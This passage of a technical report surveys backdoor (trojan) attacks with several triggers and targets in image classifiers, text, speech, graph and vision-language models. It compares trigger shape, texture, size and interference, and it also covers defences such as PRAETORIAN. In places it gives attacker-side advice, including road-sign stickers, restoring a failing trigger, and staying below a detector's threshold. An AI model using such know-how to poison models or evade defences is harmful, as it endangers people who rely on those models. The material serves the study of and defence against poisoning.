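positions, because it already touches the patch when only its edge does. An 8×8 square has 64 pixels and overlaps the filter at 100 positions. A line two pixels high and 32 wide also has 64 pixels, but it overlaps the filter at 136. (The second figure is slightly too high for CIFAR-10, where such a line runs from one edge of the image to the other and some of the positions lie outside it.)

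Koffas measured the effect of shape by training networks on CIFAR-10 with square and line triggers of equal area, all filled with random pixel values. The table gives the success rate in per cent for 64-pixel triggers, averaged over different training lengths and numbers of poisoned images.

| Position | 8×8 square | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Middle | 61.2 | 76.1 |
| Bottom | 64.4 | 71.6 |

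The lines did better in all three positions, and the two other network designs in the thesis showed the same tendency. The advantage shrank for larger triggers, which is consistent with the formula. At 289 pixels, a line overlaps the filter at only about 3% more positions than a square.

Koffas and colleagues nevertheless write that shape and pattern are not crucial, because earlier attacks succeeded with very different triggers. Their own experiments used only squares. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) similarly write in *Odyssey* that the attacker can choose a shape that is hard to notice, since the network will learn it eventually. They built a collection of 3,460 models, about half of them with trojans, using 47 patch patterns and several photo filters. But they poisoned 15% to 20% of the training data, or at least 7,500 images for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, while Koffas and colleagues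 poisoned at most 100 images. The two findings are compatible if shape matters only when the network is trained on few poisoned examples.

Collections of this kind are useful for testing detectors but less useful for comparing triggers. Edraki and colleagues rejected trojaned models whose clean accuracy differed too much from that of a clean model (by 2 points, for example), so the remaining models can't be used to tell whether some patterns reduce clean accuracy more than others. The early collections from TrojAI, the US research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, are also limited because, according to Edraki and colleagues, they contain only attacks that send one, two or all classes to a single target.

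None of these experiments tested how well a network separates triggers that differ only in shape, such as a yellow square and a yellow triangle. A 3×3 filter in the first layer covers too little of the image to detect the whole outline. It responds to short stretches of edge, and both shapes have horizontal edges between yellow and the background, so later layers have to combine these responses to tell the shapes apart. Image classifiers do this routinely, but it may require more examples than separating two colours or textures.

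Some pairs of trigger shapes fail under common augmentation. Suppose a left-pointing arrow is the trigger for "yield" and a right-pointing arrow is the trigger for "no entry". If the developer flips half of the images horizontally, half of the left arrows become right arrows labelled "yield", and half of the right arrows become left arrows labelled "no entry". Each arrow then appears equally often with both labels, so the network cannot learn either rule. A circle and a cross would avoid the problem.

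### Texture

Small filters are well suited to detecting fine textures. For example, a 3×3 filter with weights of 4 at the centre and corners and −5 at the other four positions outputs 5 × 4 − 4 × 5 = 0 on an area with a uniform brightness of 1. On a checkerboard with 1s under the positive weights and 0s under the negative ones, it outputs 20. Neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly have similar values, so this filter gives small outputs on ordinary images and a large one on a checkerboard trigger.

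Stripes are a texture that can cover the whole image. The usual version adds a wave to the brightness,

$$x'(i,j) = x(i,j) + A\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{w}\right)$$

where $j$ is the column, $w$ is the width of the image, $f$ is the number of waves across it and $A$ is their strength. With 8 waves on a 32-pixel image, the pattern repeats every four pixels. Cropping the image without resizing it moves the stripes but leaves their spacing unchanged, and every part of the image that remains still has them. An attacker could give each target its own spacing, although resizing would then bring the triggers closer together.

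A blended trigger is a faint picture or noise pattern laid over the whole image. A photo filter instead changes each pixel according to its original colour, for instance by making dark areas bluer, so the change differs from image to image.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well such triggers work after simple image processing. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one trigger each, then altered the test images either by shrinking them by two pixels and filling the gap with black, or by compressing them as JPEGs at 75% quality. The table gives attack success in per cent.

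| Trigger | Unaltered | Shrunk | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.98 | 75.20 | 41.56 |
| Blended pattern | 96.03 | 17.25 | 16.72 |
| Faint noise (L2-norm) | 99.86 | 12.21 | 9.23 |
| Reflection | 92.47 | 93.51 | 44.57 |
| Photo filter | 99.14 | 92.57 | 23.16 |
| Colour shift | 97.55 | 93.61 | 96.89 |

Shrinking an image moves its pixels and averages neighbouring ones, which destroys triggers that depend on exact pixel values. The success rates of blended patterns and faint noise drop almost to chance. Reflections, photo filters and colour shifts still work because they change larger areas consistently. Compression discards fine detail, and only the colour shift still works after it.

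The comparison somewhat favours the colour shift, because Jiang and colleagues searched for a strong version of their own trigger and took the others from earlier work. They also altered only the test images, so the results show how fragile each trigger is when the network has learned only its original form. If the developer had augmented the training images with the same changes, the network might have learned to recognise shrunken or compressed triggers.

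### Size, position and coverage

The trigger's size makes a large difference when few training images contain it. In one of Koffas's experiments, the trigger was a square in the middle of the image, and only ten of the 50,000 training images contained it.

| Square | Share of the image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 6% | 26.5% |
| 11×11 | 12% | 60.3% |
| 14×14 | 19% | 81.0% |
| 17×17 | 28% | 89.9% |

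With 50 or more poisoned images, all of these squares worked well. Koffas and colleagues found the same pattern in 768 later experiments, with squares of 4×4 to 12×12 pixels and 25 to 850 poisoned images. When they changed the labels to the target class, 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the data) gave a 100% success rate for every size of square. An attacker can therefore use a smaller trigger with more poisoned images, or a larger trigger with fewer, which should help when there are many targets.

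Edraki and colleagues found an exception where larger triggers reduced success if the target depended on the true class, although they increased it if all classes led to one target. They explain that a large patch hides more of the object, which the network must still recognise to select a target that depends on the true class. They call this arrangement "many-to-many", but this report calls it a source-dependent trojan. The reduction should not occur in multi-target trojans, where the network need not recognise the object. Harikumar and colleagues' results on face-recognition networks support this, as their 384 triggers were more successful at 8×8 pixels than at 4×4.

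The best position for a square trigger varied with its size and the network. In Koffas's first network, 8×8 squares had an average success of 61% in the middle of the image and 64% in the corners. At 17×17 pixels, the middle was better, with 95% against 87%. In ResNet-18, another network design, squares of all sizes did best in the middle. The later experiments found only small differences between four positions along the sides of the image.

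Position may matter more if it selects the target, as in *TargetNet Backdoor*. Many networks, including ResNet-18, average each filter's outputs over the whole image shortly before the final layer, a step called global average pooling. This discards most of the information about where a pattern was. Koffas used this to make triggers that work in positions not used during training. But it is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants a trigger to produce one class in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. Random crops and shifts add to the difficulty, especially if the positions are close together.

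Koffas also tested coverage separately from size by splitting triggers into pieces and scattering them across the image without changing the total number of pixels. At 196 and 289 pixels, the scattered triggers did better than compact squares in all three network designs, probably because they affected more of the filters' outputs. An attacker who alters image files can easily use a scattered trigger, but the attacker with three stickers at the roadside has to rely on compact patches because a sticker on a road sign cannot cover the whole camera image.

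### Ten kinds of trigger in one network

Li and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of trigger types within a single network. They put ten triggers into CIFAR-10 at total poisoning rates between 0.2% and 10%. On each dataset, they trained two convolutional architectures from scratch and two vision transformer architectures, which split the image into tiles and compare them with each other. The transformers had already been trained on other images and needed only 5 to 10 more rounds. Li and colleagues applied random cropping and horizontal flipping to all training images.

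The team labelled the triggered images in three ways. In "All2One", all ten triggers lead to the same class, which makes a shared-target trojan. In "All2All", every trigger moves the true class up by one, as in the handwritten-digit attack of Gu and colleagues. The third, "All2Random", comes closest to a multi-target trojan. Li and colleagues write that they replace the label of a triggered image with a random one, which could mean a new random label for each image. Nothing in the image would then predict the label, and no network could match it much more than 10% of the time. But several triggers succeed more than 99% of the time, so each one must have had a fixed target.

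The description suggests that the team drew these targets independently. If so, some triggers almost certainly shared a target, as in the CIFAR-10 network of Alex and colleagues. Ten random draws from ten classes cover only six or seven classes on average.

The table gives the results for All2Random in per cent, averaged over the four architectures.

| Trigger | 10% (500 images each) | 1% (50 each) | 0.5% (25 each) | 0.2% (10 each) |
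|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel: a single pixel | 88.74 | 66.49 | 22.67 | 12.36 |
| BadNets: checkerboard patch | 51.61 | 52.81 | 18.26 | 32.26 |
| Trojan: optimised patch | 99.73 | 83.70 | 57.18 | 12.36 |
| Adv: altered checkerboard | 41.76 | 38.89 | 41.38 | 13.48 |
| Blend: blended picture | 99.73 | 88.48 | 70.83 | 48.40 |
| SIG: stripes | 99.45 | 89.08 | 77.63 | 54.60 |
| Smooth: smooth pattern | 90.05 | 38.19 | 13.42 | 1.40 |
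| Nash: photo filter | 96.39 | 53.37 | 10.06 | 0.56 |
| WaNet: slight warping | 96.80 | 48.61 | 11.54 | 3.53 |
| Dynamic: computed for each image | 99.71 | 97.09 | 88.59 | 53.89 |
| **Average attack success** | 86.40 | 65.67 | 41.16 | 23.28 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 95.30 | 95.52 | 95.50 | 96.15 |

At 10%, all ten triggers except the two checkerboards succeed more than 88% of the time. With fewer examples, the triggers' success rates differ more. With ten images per trigger, stripes still work more than half the time, while the photo filter hardly works. Clean accuracy stays within one percentage point throughout.

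Small differences in the table mean little. At the 10% rate, the figures for individual networks all correspond to whole numbers of images out of totals of 86 to 93 (89.01%, for example, is 81 out of 91), so each trigger's score in one network seems to be based on only about 90 test images. The checkerboard also did better with 10 training images than with 25, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs or a different draw of targets. But such variation would not explain the gap between the stripes and the photo filter.

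Coverage doesn't explain that gap, since both triggers change the whole image. A more likely explanation is that stripes and blended pictures add the same pattern every time, while photo filters and warping change each image differently, so the network has to learn from ten examples what the changes have in common. The Dynamic trigger also varies from image to image and still does well, perhaps because an optimisation process makes its patterns easy to detect.

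Results on larger images show that these rankings depend on the setting. Li and colleagues added five of the triggers to a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with 26,000 training images of 224×224 pixels, and trained one convolutional network and one transformer on it. At a total rate of 1%, each trigger appeared in 52 images, almost the same number as at 1% on CIFAR-10, so the two sets of results are directly comparable.

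| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 50 images | ImageNet subset, 52 images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 52.81 | 38.60 |
| Trojan | 83.70 | 5.70 |
| Blend | 88.48 | 66.40 |
| SIG | 89.08 | 56.00 |
| Nash | 53.37 | 63.20 |

The photo filter moves from fourth place to second, and the optimised patch almost stops working. Li and colleagues suspect that full-image triggers are more prominent at high resolution. Success also varies between the two networks. The checkerboard's 38.60% is the average of 6.9% in the convolutional network and 70.3% in the transformer. The networks differ in both design and prior training, so the cause of that gap is unclear.

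Li and colleagues also compared ten triggers in one ResNet-18 network with the same triggers in ten separate networks. Average success was 97.95% for the combined network and 97.96% for the separate ones, and clean accuracy was 92.88% and 93.11% respectively. The combined network had fewer examples per trigger, since the total poisoning rate was 10% in both cases. However, it was an All2One network, so the attack didn't require it to distinguish between the triggers. With random targets, average success in ResNet-18 was about 86%, and the two checkerboards account for most of the drop.

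The choice of pattern affects attack success much more than clean accuracy, especially when poisoned examples are few. In the separate networks, where examples were plentiful, success ranged from 92.3% for stripes to 100% for the checkerboard and the blended picture, while clean accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 93.7%. In the shared network with ten images per trigger, success ranged over 54 points.

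It is harder to tell which attribute of the pattern is responsible, because the ten triggers differ in colour, shape, texture and coverage all at once. Koffas varied shape, size and position separately, but with only one target per network. A direct test would use several patches of equal size in one network, each with its own target, and vary only their colour, then only their shape and then only their texture.

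## When triggers interfere with each other

Li and colleagues put ten triggers with random targets into each network. When every trigger had 500 training images, only the two checkerboards did badly. One was the plain BadNets patch and the other, Adv, was an altered version of it. When all ten triggers led to one class, the plain checkerboard succeeded on 100.00% of images and the altered one on 99.75%. With random targets, the rates fell to 51.61% and 41.76%. The networks could evidently detect both patterns, so the likely problem is that they could not tell the two apart.

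### Why separate targets are harder than a shared one

In a shared-target trojan, the yellow square, the triangle and the striped patch might all lead to "speed limit", so a few units that respond to any sharp-edged sticker are enough. If each sticker has a different target label, the network also needs units that respond differently to each one.

When similar triggers share a target, the training examples for one can also help the network learn the others. The table compares networks that learned all ten triggers at once with the single-trigger networks reported in *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper. All are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only ten images per trigger, and the figures are attack success in per cent.

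| Trigger | Alone | Ten triggers, one target | Ten triggers, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checkerboard (BadNets) | 1.10 | 99.33 | 21.51 |
| Altered checkerboard (Adv) | 0.99 | 93.13 | 53.93 |
| Dynamic | 19.46 | 88.57 | 83.33 |
| Single pixel | 1.75 | 27.80 | 18.39 |
| Optimised patch (Trojan) | 1.31 | 21.52 | 14.61 |
| Blended pattern | 84.97 | 80.94 | 75.53 |
| Stripes | 62.81 | 70.40 | 63.22 |
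| Warping | 6.98 | 8.97 | 3.26 |
| Smooth pattern | 5.84 | 3.36 | 4.49 |
| Photo filter | 4.15 | 3.36 | 1.11 |

Ten images are far too few for either checkerboard trigger alone, but both work almost every time when the triggers share a target. The checkerboards probably benefited from other triggers as well as each other, because they had only 20 images between them, and the plain one alone still failed 89% of the time with 25. With random targets, the checkerboards lose much of this advantage. The Dynamic trigger keeps most of its gain, perhaps because it happened to be assigned the same target as a similar trigger. Each figure comes from a single network, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

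### A limit on the success of two triggers

Two triggers with different targets cannot both have high success rates unless the triggered images differ. The derivation of this limit below is original to this reference but uses a standard inequality from statistics.

Let $P_1$ be the distribution of images that carry trigger 1, and $P_2$ the distribution of images that carry trigger 2. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the success rates of the two triggers, and let $A$ be the set of all images that the classifier assigns to the first target. Then $a_1 = P_1(A)$. An image in $A$ cannot also receive the second target, so $a_2 \le 1 - P_2(A)$. Adding the two gives

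$$a_1 + a_2 \;\le\; 1 + P_1(A) - P_2(A) \;\le\; 1 + d(P_1, P_2)$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two triggers goes on an image, and an observer who knows both distributions guesses from the image which trigger was used. The best possible observer is right with probability $(1+d)/2$. The average success rate of the two triggers cannot exceed this limit, because the classifier's labels would then identify the trigger more often than the best possible observer does.

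Suppose an attacker uses a pale grey sticker for "yield" and a dark grey one for "no entry". Because the lighting varies, the pale sticker looks light in 60% of camera images and medium grey in 40%, while the dark one looks dark in 60% and medium grey in 40%. The distance is then at most 0.6, and the two success rates add up to at most 160%. A classifier that labels every medium grey sticker "yield" can reach 100% for the pale sticker and 60% for the dark one. If it labels them "no entry" instead, the rates are reversed, so the limit on the sum does not determine which trigger has the lower success rate.

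This calculation uses the images that reach the network, after the camera and any software have processed them. Processing can reduce the distance but cannot increase it. For example, if converting to greyscale makes a red patch and a green patch look almost the same, their success rates cannot add up to much more than 100%, however long the network trains.

For most pairs of patches, the limit allows both triggers to succeed every time, because two opaque patches with clearly different pixels never produce the same image and their distance is therefore 1. A network may still confuse them if it has not learned to distinguish them. The same inequality holds for the network's internal responses, so if both triggers produce the same responses in the last layer, their success rates add up to at most 100% even though the images differ.

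An attacker can make triggers less likely to be confused with each other by varying several of their properties at once. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a network to generate triggers that differ in pattern and location between target classes. The attack success rate was about 100% for every target class on all the datasets tested.

### The two checkerboards

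The average success rates of the two checkerboards with random targets add up to 93.4%, which is about what confusion between them would produce. If a network always gives one of the two target labels to an image with a checkerboard but cannot distinguish the two patterns, the rates add up to 100%. A few images that receive some other label would account for the missing 6.6 percentage points.

This is an inference, since Li and colleagues report how often each trigger succeeded but not which labels the networks output when a trigger failed. The results for individual networks support it, though. Each cell gives the plain checkerboard's success rate plus the altered one's, in per cent. MobileNet-V2 is a convolutional network like ResNet-18, and the two ViT networks are vision transformers.

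| Images per trigger | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.01 + 47.73 = 90.74 | 53.76 + 42.05 = 95.81 | 54.84 + 39.77 = 94.61 | 54.84 + 37.50 = 92.34 |
| 50 | 49.44 + 44.44 = 93.88 | 88.76 + 6.67 = 95.43 | 59.55 + 28.89 = 88.44 | 13.48 + 75.56 = 89.04 |
| 25 | 42.70 + 45.98 = 88.68 | 0.00 + 100.00 = 100.00 | 1.12 + 0.00 = 1.12 | 29.21 + 19.54 = 48.75 |
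| 10 | 21.51 + 53.93 = 75.44 | 100.00 + 0.00 = 100.00 | 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.00 | 7.53 + 0.00 = 7.53 |

None of the 16 sums exceeds 100%, although the individual rates range from 0% to 100%. With 25 images per trigger, MobileNet-V2 sent all of the altered checkerboards to their intended target and none of the plain ones. With ten images, it sent all of the plain ones and none of the altered ones. If the checkerboards were merely hard to learn, one would expect both to succeed in some of the networks.

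Confusion can also prevent the network from learning either rule. In ViT-Small, 25 images per trigger gave success rates of 98.17% and 97.11% with a shared target but only 1.12% and 0.00% with random targets. If the network cannot tell the checkerboards apart, it can do no better with random targets than give each one a probability of 50%, which leaves a loss of about 0.69 on every image with a trigger. With a shared target the loss could fall almost to zero, so learning to respond to checkerboards reduces it more.

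All this assumes that the two checkerboards had different targets. Li and colleagues do not list the targets, but if the checkerboards had shared one, both should have succeeded nearly every time with 500 images, as they did when all ten triggers led to one class. Three other results also point to a conflict between them:

- On its own, each checkerboard reached 100% with 500 images.
- When every trigger moved the true class up by one, so that both checkerboards followed the same rule, they reached 93.75% and 92.75%.
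- On the ImageNet subset, which did not include the altered checkerboard, the plain one reached 91.45% with random targets.

The similarity between the two checkerboards is a better explanation than the more general one Li and colleagues suggest, that other triggers may easily influence fixed patterns. The stripes and the blended pattern are also fixed, and both succeeded more than 99% of the time in the same networks. An attacker could probably restore either checkerboard by leaving out the other.

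### Triggers that a network learns one after another

The networks described so far learned all their triggers at once. Li and colleagues also trained triggers into a ResNet-18 network one after another, with ten passes through the training data for each. This imitates a model that a user downloads and then trains further on data from a second attacker.

The single-pixel trigger was trained first and succeeded on 91.85% of images. Its success rate fell to 40.95% after training on the plain checkerboard and to 2.48% after training on the optimised patch. Almost all the other triggers also became less successful as new ones were added, an effect Li and colleagues call overwriting.

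It is not clear why the loss was so severe. According to the paper's formulas, the earlier poisoned images stay in the training set when a new trigger is added. The same type of network also kept the single pixel at 94.53% when it learned all ten triggers together with a shared target. Ten passes may have been too few for the network to keep the old rule while learning the new one. If the experiment removed the earlier images, ordinary forgetting would explain the result, because no training examples would then reinforce the old rule.

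Some triggers also activated rules that the network had learned from other triggers, which Li and colleagues call cross-activation. After training on only the single pixel and the plain checkerboard, the network responded to several triggers that it had never seen:

| Trigger not yet in training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 100% |
| Dynamic | 100% |
| Altered checkerboard | 56% |
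| Smooth pattern | 45% |
| Photo filter | 38.51% |

Cross-activation helps the attacker when the triggers share a target, because it provides extra triggers without extra effort. When the targets differ, it harms the attack by producing the wrong target label. For example, the triangle sticker would produce "speed limit" when the attacker wanted "yield".

Li and colleagues do not state which labelling they used here, but a shared target fits best. If each trigger had its own target, the network could not learn that target before seeing any examples, so a rate of 100% would make sense only if the team counted hits on the checkerboard's target. Moving every label up by one would also give all triggers the same rule, but no trigger exceeded 86% in ResNet-18 with that labelling and all ten triggers at once. The experiment therefore probably shows overwriting without any conflict between labels.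 With separate targets, each new trigger might do more damage, because the network would also have to unlearn the wrong label for any trigger that it already mistook for another.

### Three possible explanations

These effects have at least three possible explanations. Some triggers may have dominant features that crowd out weaker ones, some may share features, and earlier triggers may leave traces in the network's weights.

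The evidence for dominant features is mixed. If strong triggers crowd out weak ones, the weak ones should do worse in a shared network than alone. With ten images per trigger, the photo filter, the smooth pattern and the warping almost always failed both in the shared network and alone. With 50 images and a shared target, the success rate of warping fell from 97.77% alone to 76.01% in the shared network, and that of the photo filter fell from 37.10% to 20.63%, as the explanation predicts. But the single pixel's success rate rose from 44.23% to 70.18%, and the optimised patch's rose from 16.35% to 77.80%. A low success rate in a network with many triggers therefore doesn't by itself show that one trigger has displaced another.

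The explanation that triggers share features has better support. It accounts for why the checkerboards needed fewer examples with a shared target and how a network can respond to a trigger it has never seen. Li and colleagues think the plain checkerboard, the optimised patch and the Dynamic trigger have similar pixel distributions. That does not obviously explain why the blended pattern, which is noise across the whole image, also activated the checkerboard's rule every time. The network may have learned to respond to almost any unusual fine detail, which is enough when there is only one target.

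But cross-activation does not reliably predict which triggers a network will confuse when it learns them together. The optimised patch activated the checkerboard's rule 100% of the time, yet it reached its own target 99.73% of the time when the network learned all ten triggers with random targets. The altered checkerboard activated that rule only 56% of the time, but it was the one trigger that the network apparently could not separate from the plain checkerboard. A network can learn to distinguish triggers that share some features if it sees examples of both and enough other features differ. The 56% is still surprisingly low for two such similar patterns, and the short training for each trigger may partly explain it.

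Several triggers can coexist in a language model with little interference. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) put three trigger phrases into the same training data, and each one's success rate stayed within 2% of its rate alone. The paper suggests that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. The success rates are weak evidence for this, since triggers with a shared target could also keep their rates while using the same features.

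Residual traces are the hardest of the three to test with these data. After the network had trained on the Dynamic trigger, the optimised patch succeeded 93.66% of the time. Li and colleagues count this as cross-activation, but the network had trained on the patch earlier and may simply have retained what it learned. When the network had trained on the optimised patch but not yet on any Dynamic examples, it responded to the Dynamic trigger 79.18% of the time, which cannot be a trace of earlier Dynamic training. The single pixel's success rate fell to 2.48%, so whatever remains in the weights may be too weak to produce the target label. Training the Dynamic trigger into a clean network and then testing the optimised patch would distinguish cross-activation from a residual trace.

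### Interference in federated learning

Triggers also weaken each other in vertical federated learning, which Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) study in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*. In this kind of system, several organisations train a model together, each with different information about the same people or objects. For example, an insurer may have the labels, while a clinic and a maker of fitness trackers have the measurements. The clinic and the tracker company each send the insurer an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises their part of a record, and the insurer's model combines the embeddings into a prediction. A malicious participant can put a trigger into its own part of a record.

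Zhao and colleagues extended existing single-target attacks to target every class at once. Some triggers became slightly less successful when they had to coexist, while others lost most of their success. The clearest case is an attack called BackSplitVFL on a dataset of satellite images with four classes. With one target at a time, it averaged 100% success across the classes. With all four as targets at once, it reached 100% for the largest class but failed completely for the other three.

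The four success rates in the combined attack add up to 100%, the most that a model could achieve if it could not tell the triggers apart. An inability to distinguish them would also explain why the largest class had the highest success rate. The attack divided its labelled examples among the classes in proportion to their size, and a model that has to give all triggers the same label does best with the most common target. But the total number of labelled examples was the same as in the attacks with one target, so the model had fewer examples of each target to learn from. Either problem could have caused the failures, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell which did.

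A second experiment had two malicious participants. Success was substantially higher than with one attacker when both targeted the same class, and significantly lower when they targeted different classes. This resembles the contrast between the checkerboards with shared and separate targets, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether both attackers triggered the same record. If they did, one of them had to fail each time, because the model gives each record only one label. We could not then tell from the lower success whether the model confused their triggers.

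Attack success can also vary greatly within a single training run. On a vehicle dataset, the success rate of another attack, BAEVFL, dropped from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes through the data and returned to 100% two passes later. A difference in success between one attacker and two is therefore convincing only if it persists over repeated runs.

### Two triggers in one image

If an image contains two triggers with different targets, at least one of them must fail, even if the network can tell them apart perfectly. When the network has learned each trigger from separate images, the training loss includes no images with both triggers, so it does not specify which target label the network should output for them.

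In the earlier calculation, a stop sign had a score of 9 for "stop" and 1 for "yield", and a triangle added 15 to "yield". Suppose that "speed limit" also starts at 1 and that a yellow square adds 17 to it. With both stickers on the sign, the scores are 18 for "speed limit", 16 for "yield" and 9 for "stop", which gives "speed limit" a probability of about 88%. The network outputs "speed limit" because the square happens to add slightly more to its label's score than the triangle does. Nobody chose that difference, and another training run could reverse it.

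Full-image triggers may also combine to resemble a third trigger. If one colour shift adds 10 to red and another adds 10 to green, an image with both has 10 more of each. A network that learned this combined shift as the trigger for a third class might predict that class instead. Stickers on different parts of a sign do not have this problem because they change different pixels.

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring such cases with their "hybrid trigger". They blended four triggers (the plain checkerboard, Dynamic, the photo filter and the warping) into each poisoned image and used the same target for all the images. The hybrid succeeded at least 90% of the time. The photo filter alone reached 96.70% early in training but settled at 52.86%, and the warping alone fell from 45.81% to 21.37%. The blended pattern and the stripes, which were not part of the hybrid, also worked temporarily.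 The network learned to respond partly to the components and partly to the combination. Because there was only one target, the experiment could not test which label the network would output when triggers with different targets appear together.

An attacker who wants a predictable result when two triggers appear together can add training images that carry both, with a label of their choice. Each pair then acts as another trigger with its own term in the training loss. Three triggers form only three pairs, but ten form 45. With ten triggers, an attacker with 5,000 altered images would have to divide them among 55 rules instead of ten, leaving about 90 images per rule instead of 500.

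## Multi-target trojans in text, audio, graph and vision-language models

Attackers can also plant trojans in models that read words, sound recordings or networks of linked records, and in models that write sentences instead of choosing a label. The triggers may have no colour or shape, but they have other properties that an attacker can vary:

| Data | Typical trigger | What can set two triggers apart |
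|---|---|---|
| Text | A few words added to the input | The words, their order, their number and their position |
| Sound | Noise laid over a recording | The sound, its length and its starting time |
| Graphs | Extra nodes attached to an existing node | The features of the new nodes, their number and their links |
| Images with text as output | A faint pattern over the whole picture | The pattern, as in an image classifier |

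### Ten triggers in a text classifier

In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) built multi-target trojans for text and sound to test STRIP-ViTA, their method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger. The text model, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word), sorted consumer complaints about financial products into ten categories, each with its own trigger.

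All ten triggers had success rates between 96.53% and 100%, but clean accuracy fell to 64.35%, compared with 78.90% for a clean network. The ten digit-shaped triggers that STRIP put into a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Having to tell the triggers apart is unlikely to be the main cause of the low clean accuracy. In a second model, Gao and colleagues assigned all ten triggers the same target category, so the model did not need to distinguish them, and clean accuracy was just as low, at 64%.

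The amount of poisoning is a more likely cause. Each trigger was used in 3,000 altered complaints out of the 100,773 in the training set, so ten triggers meant altering about 30% of them. A network with one trigger and 3,000 altered complaints had a clean accuracy of 78.78%, almost the same as the clean network's. Going from one trigger to ten also raised the poisoning from 3% to 30%, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

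In *Marksman Backdoor*, heavy poisoning did similar damage to the Tiny ImageNet network with reflection triggers. Networks make many mistakes on both tasks even without heavy poisoning, which may make them more vulnerable to it than a traffic-sign classifier is.

Gao and colleagues write that an attacker would have to tune the attack's settings, which they leave to future work. An obvious first step would be to give each of the ten triggers 300 altered complaints instead of 3,000. Until somebody tries this, the loss of 14.55 points is a result from one untuned model and only weak evidence about text in general.

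Their tests of trigger length agree better with the image results. A one-word trigger succeeded 69.86% of the time on the complaints, while triggers of two to fifteen words all succeeded more than 97% of the time. Extra words seem to help in the same way as extra pixels in a patch, although the second word accounted for most of the gain.

### Two noises in a speech classifier

The sound model recognised the spoken digits "zero" to "nine" in one-second recordings. Gao and colleagues used noise in the first half of the recording as the trigger for "zero" and noise in the second half as the trigger for "one". They added each trigger to 500 of the 11,360 training recordings.

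Clean accuracy was 85.59%, less than one point below a clean network's 86.43%, even though the two triggers altered almost 9% of the data. Gao and colleagues give the two triggers' success rates only in a chart. In a separate network whose only trigger was noise in the second half of the recording, the attack succeeded 95.27% of the time.

The timing of the noise works here like the position of a trigger in an image, and it probably has the same weakness. An attacker who edits sound files can place the noise exactly, but one who plays it aloud near a microphone has to hit the correct half-second. Noise that straddles the middle of the recording might trigger either wrong label. Using two noises of different pitch would avoid this problem, but the experiment did not test that.

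### Extra nodes in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In Cora, a standard benchmark, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. A graph neural network makes this prediction from the features of the paper and its neighbours. To plant a trojan, an attacker attaches a few invented nodes to some papers in the training data and changes the labels of those papers. When the attacker later attaches similar nodes to another paper, the network predicts the wrong subject.

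*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the size of such a trigger affects a single-target attack on Cora. The attack succeeded 74.81% of the time with one invented node per paper and 97.30% of the time with five. Larger triggers thus make attacks more successful in graphs, as they do in images, but the larger trigger also lowered clean accuracy from 82.96% to 79.26%.

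The paper mainly presents PRAETORIAN, a defence that gives every node in the training graph two scores. The first measures how well a separate network can reconstruct the node's features from its neighbours, because trigger nodes tend to follow a regular pattern. The second measures how much the predictions for the neighbours change when the defender hides the node's features. PRAETORIAN combines the scores and picks out the clear outliers. It then removes these nodes from the ordinary training data and trains the classifier not to give them the attacker's label.

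Neither score depends on the number of targets, but the step that follows does. With one target, PRAETORIAN can assume that all the relabelled nodes share a label and use this to find more of them. For a multi-target trojan, Yang and colleagues drop the assumption and treat each suspicious label as a separate group. They tested this version on multi-target forms of two existing attacks:

| Attack | Success before defence | Success after defence | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
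|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | 90.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| UGBA | 96.0% | 2.2% | 81.8% | 82.9% |

The rates before the defence show that several targets can coexist in a graph network. Yang and colleagues do not state the number of targets alongside these results or give success rates for individual targets.

PRAETORIAN needs the poisoned training graph, so it cannot help a user who has only the finished model. It also discards any group of fewer than five suspicious nodes as noise. An attacker who spread a few altered nodes over many targets might stay below that limit, although the network might not learn the rules from so few examples.

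### Captions instead of class labels

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in words. It has no list of classes, so the target of a trojan is content that the attacker wants in the answer. In the main experiments of *MTAttack*, each trigger was meant to produce a caption about a particular public figure, whatever the picture showed. *MTAttack* counts the attack as successful if the caption contains that trigger's target, and separately counts captions that contain another trigger's target as confusion.

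Li and colleagues' results on the two checkerboards don't include that second count, and only the sums of the success rates suggested that the network was mixing the checkerboards up. Here the mix-ups are counted directly. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with about seven billion weights, on Flickr-30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Where there are two figures, the first is success and the second is confusion, both in per cent.

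| Trigger | 1 target | 2 targets | 4 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pictures | 99.80 | 95.45 / 4.50 | 92.35 / 7.43 |
| Stripes | 93.00 | 51.10 / 45.40 | 27.93 / 69.43 |
| Reflections | 97.90 | 67.95 / 29.00 | 48.23 / 50.25 |
| Warping | 3.30 | 10.35 / 11.10 | 9.98 / 31.20 |
| VL-Trojan (optimised noise) | 99.90 | 94.80 / 5.05 | 92.18 / 7.73 |
| MTAttack | 99.90 | 98.45 / 1.55 | 98.13 / 1.85 |

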